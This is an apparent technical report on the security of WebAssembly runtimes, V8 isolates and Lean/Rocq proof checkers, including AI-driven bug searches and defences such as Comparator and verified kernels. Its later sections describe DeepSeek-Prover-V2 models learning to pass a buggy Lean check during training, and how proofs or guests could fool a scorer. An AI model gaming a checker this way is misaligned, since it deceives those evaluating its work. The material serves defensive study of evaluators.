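When a WebAssembly guest chooses which function to call at run time, it gives an index into a table of functions. The runtime checks that the index is within the table and that the function there has the type the caller expects. The machine code and the call stack lie outside linear memory, so the guest cannot overwrite them the way attackers often do in C programs.

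WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message. A module can do these things only through imported host functions, and the host controls which ones are available. Each import is therefore a capability, and a module without imports can only compute. WASI is a standard set of optional host functions for files, clocks and networking.

These rules protect the host from the guest but do little to protect data inside the guest. Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020) showed in *Everything Old is New Again* that a C program with a memory error can still corrupt its own data after compilation to WebAssembly. If a program that scores a model's code shares one linear memory with that code, the code may be able to overwrite its score without breaking any rule of WebAssembly.

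### What the soundness proof covers

WebAssembly's designers, unlike Java's, published a formal description of the type system with the language. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018), Watt translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle and gave machine-checked proofs of preservation and progress, exposing several mistakes in the draft standard. Because the language's definition includes bounds checks, a valid module that runs as defined never reads or writes outside its memory. In *Iris-Wasm* (2023), Rao, Georges and colleagues proved a form of robust safety, in which a module's private state keeps its invariants while the module interacts with unknown code.

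Watt's proof covered almost the whole WebAssembly language of its day, but it applies to an ideal machine that carries out each instruction exactly. Real hosts run machine code produced by a compiler, and usually nothing checks the compiler's output.

The sandbox depends on the compiler handling bounds checks correctly. Testing i + o + k ≤ m before every access would be slow, so runtimes try to avoid the test. In the original design, i and o are both 32-bit numbers, so their sum fits in 33 bits. The runtime can therefore reserve a large, empty range of addresses after the guest's memory, where the processor will stop any stray access. In 2023, Wasmtime's default compiler got this arithmetic wrong on x86-64, the usual processor type for servers. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package*, it could produce a 35-bit address, which let a guest reach up to 32 GiB from the start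 of its memory, while the default settings protected at most 6 GiB. The guest's module was valid and the soundness theorem was true, but the theorem didn't cover the machine code the compiler produced.

A separate checker can reduce this dependence on the compiler. VeriWasm, which Johnson and colleagues presented in 2021, checks whether machine code produced by an earlier WebAssembly compiler stays within its sandbox. Schneider and colleagues favoured this approach twenty years before.

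The host functions also need their own assurance. On Windows, Wasmtime blocked guests from using certain file names that refer to devices, but until 2024 it missed alternative spellings of those names. The mistake was in the developers' incomplete list of forbidden names, not in the compiler. vm2's developers had made the same mistake with modules.

### The search of April 2026

Wasmtime's developers had taken more care than most. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) lists their precautions: they write the runtime in Rust with limited unsafe code, audit the outside libraries it depends on, use formal proofs for part of the compiler, and fuzz continuously, which means automatically generating huge numbers of test inputs and looking for crashes.

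In March and April, team members at Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego spent three weeks using language models to search Wasmtime for bugs. Their system used several AI agents to analyse the code for different processors and compilers, then tried to reproduce each suspected bug. The team concentrated on Wasmtime's two compilers and the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust. People also pointed the models at code they considered tricky, so the results reflect the maintainers' knowledge as well as the models' ability.

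On 9 April the project published twelve advisories with fixes. The search had found eleven of the flaws. A user, Flavio Castelli, had come across the other in ordinary use, and no guest could trigger it. The batch was the project's largest, triple the total for 2025, and its two critical flaws doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. GitLab lists three advisories for 2025, where "triple" implies four, but the Bytecode Alliance's announcement list shows four Wasmtime security releases that year.

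| Where the flaws lay | Flaws, of 11 | Severity | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, the newer compiler | 4 | 1 critical, 2 moderate, 1 low | Guest reaches the host's memory |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | 1 critical, 1 moderate | Guest reaches the host's memory |
| Strings passed between components | 3 | Moderate | Host reads or writes in the wrong place |
| Other data passed between components | 1 | Moderate | Host crashes |
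| Memory allocator | 1 | Low | One guest sees another's old data |

The compilers accounted for six of the eleven flaws, although Bytecode Alliance estimates that each compiler has received thousands of engineer-hours of work. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that production systems have used most and developers had examined most closely. One affected only hosts that had chosen Winch. The other affected Cranelift only on ARM64, the processor type in phones and a growing number of servers. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, this second flaw did not affect hosts that kept Wasmtime's default protections against speculative execution. Most users were therefore safer than the severity scores suggest.

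The string flaws came from the component model, a newer layer that lets modules from different languages exchange structured data. To pass a string, the host requests space from the receiving guest and writes the string there. In one flaw, the host did not check the address the guest returned, so a guest could make the host write up to 4 GiB away from the start of the guest's memory. This made the host a confused deputy. vuln.today's *Wasmtime* explains that, with the default settings, such a write normally just crashes the process. Rudra found the same kind of weakness in Rust libraries.

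Wasmtime's own fuzzing had tested whether valid strings arrived correctly but had never tried invalid ones. The team thinks testing invalid strings could conceivably have found all three flaws. Wasmtime also had no continuous fuzzing on ARM64, because the Google service it used offered no ARM64 machines. Some of the search's success therefore came in areas that had received little ordinary testing.

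Six of the eleven flaws involved features added after the first version of WebAssembly, either the component model or the extension to 64-bit memories and tables. The 64-bit extension also weakens the old method of bounds checking, because no runtime can reserve enough empty addresses to catch every 64-bit index.

The search yielded less after its first week, and after the second week it found no new security flaws.

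### When verified code changes

The critical flaw in Cranelift is the most instructive of the eleven, because it was in code that researchers had already verified.

Cranelift translates a module into an internal language, then uses rules to replace each operation with instructions for a particular processor. A rule is correct if, for every input that meets its conditions, the new instructions give the same result as the original operation. A single 64-bit input has 2^64 possible values, too many to test, but a program called a solver can prove that a rule is correct for all of them or produce a counterexample. VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues applied this method to Cranelift in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (2024), reproducing three known bugs and finding two new ones.

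The solver works on a model of the rules, which people have to update when the compiler changes. Developers changed some rules in Wasmtime 32, about a year before the AI search, and nobody updated the model. One change introduced an error in how the compiler calculated certain addresses on ARM64. According to GitLab's summary, the machine code could then calculate the same address separately for the bounds check and for the access itself, and get different results. In a hypothetical case, a guest with 1,000 bytes of memory might pass the check at address 40 and then read from address 4,000.

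After the AI search found the bug, the team updated the model and reran the solver, which found the same bug. An existing proof method could have caught it before release if someone had applied the method to the change.

This proof covered the right rules, but the rules then changed, whereas the Java proofs omitted null and so never covered the language that people used. The maintainers' remedy is to move the verification into Wasmtime's own repository, so that every change to the rules has to pass the solver. Without that, anyone, including a model, can find unproved code by reading the record of changes since the last proof.

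Even an up-to-date proof of these rules would cover only one stage of one compiler. It would not have revealed the flaws in Winch or the string handling.

### Flaws published after April

More advisories followed within weeks. On 30 April, as announced in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026), the project fixed a moderate flaw that let a guest crash the host by requesting an enormous table. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) preceded the fix for a high-severity file-interface flaw that let a guest truncate a file even though the host had denied it write permission. A medium-severity flaw in the package that supplies these host functions followed in June, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53648 · Crates.Io · Wasmtime-Wasi* (2026). Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2026-0223* lists a low-severity Wasmtime advisory from the end of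 July.

In October, Wasmtime's maintainers disclosed two much worse flaws in Cranelift. Either could let a malicious module escape, and the maintainers rated each 9.9 out of 10. One was a numbering overflow inside the compiler that could make it use the wrong value, causing a type confusion on every kind of processor. This flaw ended Cranelift's good record on x86-64, at least for older releases. The other affected only ARM64 and let a module redirect execution to a location of its choosing. Hosts with April's ARM64 fix were still exposed to it. On 4 December, OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) reported another critical flaw in the compiler, an overflow in the distances that its jump instructions use.

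The October flaw that affected all processors was absent from Wasmtime 43, the newest release in April, but present in older versions that the project still supported. April's search could not have found it if it covered only the newest code. The ARM64 flaw had been in Cranelift since 2020, according to vuln.today, so it was in the code that the team searched. December's flaw was probably there too, since OffSeq lists every release before the fixes as affected. The search had therefore stopped finding anything new while at least one critical flaw, and probably two, remained in a compiler the team was concentrating on. When a search stops finding flaws, it has reached the limit of its models, instructions and computing time, and more flaws may remain.

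vuln.today's summaries name no finders for the later flaws, so they do not show how many AI tools discovered. AI tools may well have found some, because the Wasmtime team had decided in April to pursue continuous scanning with language models and to require an AI search of every new feature at its highest level of support. The maintainers reported no attacks that used the October flaws, and by 26 October neither was on CISA's list of flaws that attackers had exploited.

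Only hosts running a supported version receive fixes. The project supports most releases for two months and every twelfth release for two years. Support for version 24 ended on 20 August 2026, so hosts still using it in October received no patch and had to upgrade.

Exposure also depends on who supplies the module. To exploit either October flaw, an attacker had to get their own module compiled, and a service that runs customers' modules compiles them routinely. A host that runs a model's Python can instead compile one trusted interpreter and let the model supply only scripts, which are never passed to the compiler. The model then has far less control over the machine code, although its scripts may still exploit bugs in the interpreter or the host functions.

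### Why V8's developers gave up on secrecy within a process

Suppose that the compiler and the host functions had no flaws at all. A guest might still read the host's secrets through the processor.

When a bounds check depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor saves time by predicting the outcome and continuing. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, and the program still runs correctly. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory, which makes later reads of that data faster. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, exploits this timing difference. The processor briefly reads a byte that the bounds check should have protected, and the discarded work leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the byte. The guest then recovers the byte by timing its reads.

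None of these steps breaks a type rule. The soundness proofs don't model caches or clocks, so they can hold for a program that still leaks information.

V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Google's Chrome browser, was an obvious target. Its developers spent more than a year on defences, which McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues describe in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019). One approach was to deny the guest an accurate clock, but a guest can repeat a measurement and average the results. If a cached read is faster by δ and random noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n measurements has an error of about σ/√n, so the difference starts to become detectable when n is around (σ/δ)². A clock that is a hundred times noisier than the signal requires about 10,000 repetitions, which a computer can perform quickly. The guest can also amplify the signal, so that one secret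 bit causes a much longer delay.

The developers also changed the compiler to add instructions that neutralise a value if the processor has reached it by a wrong guess. The added instructions slow programs down, and they have to account for each kind of guess a processor makes. The developers found no practical software remedy for one kind, in which the processor predicts whether a read depends on an earlier write. They also showed that untrusted code could build a general tool for reading all the memory in its address space. They concluded that these vulnerabilities "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on the hardware of the time.

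That conclusion concerns confidentiality, because speculative execution lets a guest read data, but the processor discards any writes made on a wrong prediction. In a training environment, a guest could perhaps learn the expected answers this way, but it could not change its score directly. Trial and error during training is also unlikely to produce such an attack, which needs many precise steps that earn no reward on their own.

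### What browsers changed

As an initial stopgap in January 2018, browser makers made their clocks coarser and disabled shared memory between threads. With shared memory, a guest can build an accurate clock from a second thread that does nothing but count.

The lasting change was to rely on the operating system again to enforce the boundary. Later that year Chrome turned on site isolation for most desktop users, which runs pages from different websites in separate processes. A page may still be able to read all the memory in its process, but that memory should no longer contain another site's secrets. Google estimated that site isolation used about 10 to 13% more memory. Firefox followed in 2021. Browsers have since restored shared memory for pages that accept strict limits on what they load from other sites.

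In 2021 Google's security engineers showed that the threat was real on ordinary computers by publishing a demonstration in which JavaScript running in Chrome read memory at about a kilobyte per second. They wanted to persuade website developers to keep sensitive data out of processes that could also run untrusted code.

### V8 isolates for agents' code

An isolate is a separate instance of V8 with its own heap. Cloudflare puts many customers' isolates in one process because an isolate starts in milliseconds and needs little memory. Its Dynamic Workers, which AI agents can use, let a program quickly start an isolate for code that a model has just written and discard it afterwards. Isolates in one process share an address space, as the guests of isolated-vm do. Chrome's developers stopped using this arrangement for pages from different sites.

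*Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (Varda, 2020) describes how Cloudflare, accepting that V8 alone cannot stop Spectre, tries to make attacks too slow to be useful. The clock that a guest can read advances only after input or output, not while its code computes. Guests get no threads or shared memory, so they cannot easily build their own clock. An attacker can still time the guest from another computer, but the network adds a lot of noise.

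Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, including Varda, tested how well this works in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021). Using a remote timing server and an amplified signal, they leaked 120 bits an hour. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes slightly more than two hours, and a guest that runs for ten seconds gets about a third of a bit. As a defence, they monitored the processor's performance counters for signs of an attack and moved suspicious guests into separate processes. The detector wrongly flagged 0.61% of guests, which reduces speed somewhat but not security. Missed attacks are a greater concern, because the detector was good at recognising attacks the researchers knew, but an attacker who looks for a different pattern may be harder to detect.

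Ordinary bugs in V8 are a more immediate danger than Spectre, since they can give a guest control of the process. Groß (2024), a V8 developer, reported in *The V8 Sandbox* that every Chrome exploit Google caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that about 60% of these flaws were in V8. Many were subtle logic errors in the compiler. Rewriting V8 in Rust would not remove them, because the memory corruption happens in the machine code that V8 generates. Google instead built a barrier inside V8, designed to keep an attacker who can already corrupt the JavaScript heap from spreading the damage to the rest of the process. Cloudflare also uses this barrier, along with a processor feature that can block one isolate from reading another's heap.

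There is little independent evidence on how these services would fare against a capable model. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested no product based on isolates or WebAssembly, and they excluded hardware side channels and attacks by one customer on another. A host can at least limit what a successful attack would gain by keeping passwords and keys in a separate process. The guest gets a function for sending approved requests, and the separate process adds the key. A guest that reads all of its own process's memory then finds no key, although it can still misuse the function.

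## AI searches for flaws in proof checkers

A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, which is written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians use checkers for theorems, and engineers use them to show that a product meets its specification. Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches the specification.

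Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, two widely used systems, check proofs by checking types, so they depend on the same kind of machinery as the verifiers for Java and WebAssembly. A proof succeeds as soon as the checker accepts it, whereas a sandboxed program has to run before it can do damage, and a later check may still stop it.

### Proofs as programs

In both systems a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives an example in Lean, where a proof that the real number ρ is less than 1 has the type "ρ < 1", just as ρ itself has the type ℝ. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every whole number has some property is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has the property. To check a proof, the computer checks whether the program's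 type matches the statement.

The statement False is a type with no values. In logic anything follows from a contradiction, and likewise a program that obtains a value of type False can produce a value of any other type. An unsoundness bug that lets the checker accept one proof of False is therefore enough to prove every statement, true or not. The Java flaw that Amin and Tate found works on the same principle, with null as the false evidence, but a proof checker has no run-time check like the JVM's to catch the error.

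People rarely write these programs by hand. They usually write a series of tactics, commands that transform the statement until nothing remains to prove, and the tactics build the program. Tactics are programs too, and users can write their own. Rocq and Lean also come with parsers, notations and extensive automation. According to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), users need not trust any of this, because a small core called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if faulty automation introduced an error. Schneider and colleagues favoured the same arrangement for compilers.

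In ordinary use, however, the tactics run in the same process as the kernel. Checking a stranger's Lean proof in the usual way also runs the stranger's code, which can do anything on the machine. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

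### Stérin's search of Rocq and Lean

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin set Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. With tips from experts and about 72 hours of compute, the model found seven in Rocq, where about one a year had been usual. In Lean it found none in the official kernel and three in unofficial kernels, other programs that check the same proofs.

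Rocq's old rate of one discovered flaw a year more likely reflected how hard people were looking than how many flaws it contained. Otherwise, a search of a few days should have found nothing. Past counts for other systems are suspect for the same reason. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, quotes a preprint stating that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the version released in 2017. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, an older proof assistant, and adds that for all he knows somebody will find a monstrous one tomorrow.

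Stérin's experiment is much weaker as a comparison between Rocq and Lean. The tips were uneven, and a tip about where to look can save most of the work of a search. The search may therefore have found no flaws in Lean's official kernel as much because of the guidance as because of the kernel itself. The result also came from only one model with a limited budget. As with the search of Wasmtime a few weeks later, failing to find more flaws did not show that none remained.

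### Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026

On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, so the developers did not consider the bug a new attack vector.

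Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. Lean detected no gaps in Kumar's proof, which passed both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

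The Collatz proof was false, and Lean's creator describes how the bug behind it was reported and fixed in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut the proof down to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. The kernel had failed to type-check one part of certain recursive data types. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source files, does check that part, so only a program that sends its definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that Lean's underlying theory was sound.

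Brossard lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected. If he is right, the flaw was already there in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in the official kernel. Brossard also quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening" in a comment on the report.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), which covers the 10 August release, lists fixes for three soundness bugs besides the two from July, a fix for another possible one, and several precautions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which his company's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes, which came out on 21 August. One flaw was in how the kernel reused the results of earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent later built two different exploits from it. Another was an incomplete test of whether a term is a statement.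 The third was a counter overflow in Lean's runtime that could corrupt memory, but only on machines with at least 18 GB of free RAM.

In total, eight soundness flaws in the kernel and the code around it were fixed within 31 days. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the Collatz proof appeared when it did because models strong enough to find such a bug had just become available. OpenAI's later reports fit that explanation.

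Very little of this affects people who check their own work. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three of Selsam's flaws need deliberately constructed input and cannot arise from ordinary source code. An honest mathematician could have used Lean for years without encountering one, so honest use had done little to reveal them.

### A contradiction between two evaluators

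In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the company found the flaw behind the short "proof" while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review.

The flaw was outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition, or it can compile the expression to machine code and run that, which is much faster. A proof may rely on the compiled result if the user accepts that the compiler and the library's compiled functions are correct. For certain extreme inputs, one low-level string function gave different answers by the two methods. A proof could combine both answers to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement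 can be proved from that contradiction. Wasmtime's compiler bugs were also mismatches between compiled code and the definition it was supposed to follow.

Lean's editor showed its usual check marks next to the theorem. But whenever a proof relies on compiled code, Lean records this as an extra axiom, a statement assumed without proof. A user who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen it. The developers fixed the function's memory error about three hours after the report and the disagreement between the two answers five days after the report.

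### Comparator

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be malicious. They built it for the AIMO mathematics competitions, whose organisers wanted to score Lean proofs written by language models and needed a judge that the models could not fool. Lean's *Comparator* sets out the procedure:

1. Somebody trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with a placeholder where the proof should go.
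2. The untrusted party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds each file inside an operating system sandbox and exports the results as data.
4. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
6. It passes the exported proof to the kernel, and to a second kernel if the user has asked for one.

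The export matters most here because the solution's tactics run to completion inside the sandbox, and the kernel that checks the proof receives only data and never shares a process with the solution's code. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because Lean maps them directly into memory and an attacker could tamper with them. The developers moved the security boundary from the language to the operating system, as Oracle and the browser makers had done.

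Exporting the proof and checking it in a clean process was enough to stop Hulin's bug, which needed a hostile program beside the kernel. The axiom check stops the string flaw. The Collatz proof still passed because the export preserved the bad definition and the kernel made the same mistake in the clean process.

The table gives the first full or patch release that contained each fix. "Comparator" in the last column means Comparator with only the official kernel.

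| Release | Where the flaw was | Finder | What stops a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel | Kumar, with AI assistance | A current nanoda, but not one a week old |
| 10 August | Kernel and module system (two flaws) | Not named | Comparator |
| 10 August | Kernel | Not named | nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, reuse of comparisons | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda |
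| 21 August | Kernel, test for statements | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | Runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
| 14 September | Compiled string function | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | The list of axioms |

With only the official kernel, Comparator would have stopped four of these nine flaws. The other five apparently survive the export. A current copy of nanoda catches four of those five, which is a strong reason to run it, but someone looking for a flaw could still exploit the remaining one.

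### How nanoda was fooled twice

Nanoda was missing a check on a name, in a part of the language that the official kernel handled correctly. It did not have the flaw that the Collatz proof exploited in the official kernel. Kumar's proof used both flaws, through an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that nanoda inspected but accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the kernel bug makes such combinations possible, since an attacker can hide an exploit for the second checker in the part that the first one skips.

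Jeremy Chen reported nanoda's flaw, and nanoda's developer fixed it, about a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, it could have learned one of the two bugs used in the attack from a public report. De Moura says a second kernel still helps, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but users have to keep both programs up to date.

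The second failure, in August, is more worrying for anyone who relies on independent checkers, because one mistake was enough. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the official kernel's incomplete test for statements. Two programmers working separately can misread the same rule, or one can copy the mistake from the other's program. Another checker, lean4lean, had shared the Collatz flaw because Mario Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of recursive data types.

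A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a search finds a usable flaw in any one kernel, and c the chance that it finds a flaw common to all of them. If the kernels are otherwise independent, the chance of fooling all k kernels is

c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

With invented values of 10% for p and 2% for c, a single kernel fails about 12% of the time, two kernels fail together about 3% of the time, and five all fail together about 2% of the time. Beyond the second kernel, most of the remaining risk comes from shared flaws, so adding more hardly helps unless their developers make different mistakes. The formula is also somewhat optimistic because it treats a model's success against one kernel as unrelated to its success against the next, when a model that is good at breaking one is probably good at breaking the others.

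### The dispute over the remedy

After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers promised more testing, hardening and independent kernels. Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks this doesn't address the real problem. He had never heard of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and the independent checker nanoda had just failed to catch the Collatz error. He considers such checkers a cumbersome backup that can fail when needed.

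Paulson prefers a method that Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. Milner designed the programming language ML so that "theorem" could be an abstract type. Only the kernel's own functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a value of this type. Other code can pass theorems around, but it must call those functions to derive new ones. The system doesn't need to store the proof, because a theorem can exist only if valid steps produced it. The kernel can also be small, since developers can assume a few principles and derive everything else from them in ordinary, untrusted code. Paulson argues that the systems that store proofs seem to be the ones that put everything into the kernel.

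His argument about size is a good one. The Collatz flaw was in the kernel's special support for a complicated kind of data type, and several of August's fixes and precautions concerned the same area. If untrusted code had built those types out of simpler ones, a mistake there would have produced an error message and no theorem. His remark about independent checkers stayed true for about three weeks after he published it on 30 July. By 21 August, nanoda had caught both of the exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the kernel's reuse of comparisons. These exploits were demonstrations sent to the developers. They show that an independent checker can work as a backup to the kernel, though none is known to have caught a false proof that somebody was trying to pass off as real.

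Milner's method has another weakness when models write the proofs. It is a language sandbox, so one unchecked cast would let a tactic forge a theorem. That risk is acceptable when the person writing the tactics wants a correct proof, but when a capable model writes them, storing the proof is worth the memory, because a checker can then examine it where the model's code cannot reach. A small kernel that checks exported proofs would combine the advantages of both approaches, and Paulson's argument about size does not rule this out.

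The remaining proposal is to prove the kernel correct. Carneiro had started on this with lean4lean, which includes a formal account of Lean's type theory and an unfinished proof that the checker follows it. In July the proof did not yet cover the recursive data types where the Collatz flaw lay. De Moura believes that finishing that part would have exposed the bug, much as an up-to-date proof would have exposed Cranelift's flaw on ARM64.

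By October the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, offered a verified kernel called con-leche, which de Moura (2026) introduces in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can all be read as statements about sets, with every accepted statement true. No such reading makes False true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The kernel is also fast, checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executing about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

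The theorem assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. It is more worrying that the official kernel checked the proof, since models had been breaking that kernel all summer and a model wrote this long proof. An accidental exploit is very unlikely, given how contrived the known ones are, and Breitner supervised the work. Checking con-leche's proof with kernels that share no code with the official one would reduce the doubt further.

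Even a correct theorem about con-leche covers only its source code. Running con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and on Lean's runtime, which manages memory and does arithmetic with large numbers. One of August's flaws was in that runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To pass both kernels, a false proof that exploited a compiler or runtime bug would have to work against both Lean's tools and Rust's, which de Moura considers very unlikely. The kernels would share any mistake in the algorithm, but the theorem covers the algorithm.

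Lean now ships with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command checks an exported project with all of them, and with a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupt. The Lean FRO has therefore taken up two of the three remedies. The verified kernels are probably the more important, because a proof rules out a whole class of mistakes whoever makes them, while nanoda's second failure showed that separate authors can make the same mistake. Paulson's smaller kernel would still help, because it would be easier to prove correct and would have less room for mistakes.

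### What a kernel cannot check

Even if all five kernels are correct, a model can earn credit for a worthless proof by proving the wrong statement. Comparator's documentation gives an example with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A challenge leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this because every step is valid, and its developers say that a person or another verifier must check any answer of this kind.

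After Levent Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a critic objected that the kernel had checked only how the proof was put together, not whether the argument held. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers that these are the same thing for a formal proof. It separates three questions that people have confused in public: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking program is sound, and whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Kernel bugs bear on the second. For Alpöge's proof, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative reported that Lean's kernel and independent checkers had checked the exported proof. Such checks are the right response to the events of the summer.

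In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code from a model carries important evidence, but that someone has to run a few tests on it first. It rejects two common reactions. Some readers took the Lean code as a guarantee. Others concluded that it showed very little, citing the kernel bugs and the tendency of models to hack rewards. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, used a Lean flaw during training. By 12 November nobody had run such tests systematically on OpenAI's collection.

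## Models that learned to cheat a checker during training

Stérin told his model to look for flaws in Rocq and Lean. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, only wanted its models to prove theorems, but they came to rely on a flaw in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, one with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 7 billion. The paper presents two of the smaller model's proofs as examples of an unexpected new skill, but both proofs were invalid.

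### How training rewards an accidental pass

DeepSeek trained the models in two ways, both of which treated any proof that Lean accepted as correct, even if it passed because of a bug. In the first, called expert iteration, the current model attempted problems that earlier versions could not solve. The developers added every accepted proof to the training data and trained the next model to imitate it. They then used reinforcement learning, where in each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

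The reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the attempts at each problem with one another. In its standard form, attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If k of n attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of √((n − k)/k). With 32 attempts, that is 1 if half of them pass and about 5.6 if only one does. If none pass, the model learns nothing from the problem.

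A cheat gets its strongest reinforcement on problems that the model cannot solve honestly, where it may be the only attempt that passes. DeepSeek selected problems that were difficult but that the model could already solve before reinforcement learning began. If "could solve" meant that Lean had accepted at least one proof, problems that the model had passed only by cheating would have qualified.

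The model first has to produce the cheat by accident, but with 8,192 attempts in each round, even a rare cheat is likely to appear soon.

### The bug in Lean's front end

Lean has a command that searches its library for a theorem that fits the current step of a proof. The command is a writing aid and should not remain in a finished proof. Unless it finds a complete answer, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which was about nine months old. In that version, if the proof also contained a certain kind of unrelated error, Lean displayed neither the warning nor the error message, and it left the theorem out of its records. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that its checking program relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way. Such a program would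 accept the incomplete proof because no warning appeared.

Lean's kernel never received these proofs, so it was not at fault. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced them to a small example and asked Lean's developers how serious the problem was. Kim Morrison replied that it was a bad user interface bug but not a soundness bug. Since Lean had not recorded the false theorem, nobody could use it to prove anything else.

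As far as Zhu knew, nobody had reported the bug before. A change in Lean 4.13 had already removed the form of it that DeepSeek's models used, so a newer version would have displayed the warning. Zhu then found a related form in the current version, and the developers fixed it two days later.

### How readers noticed

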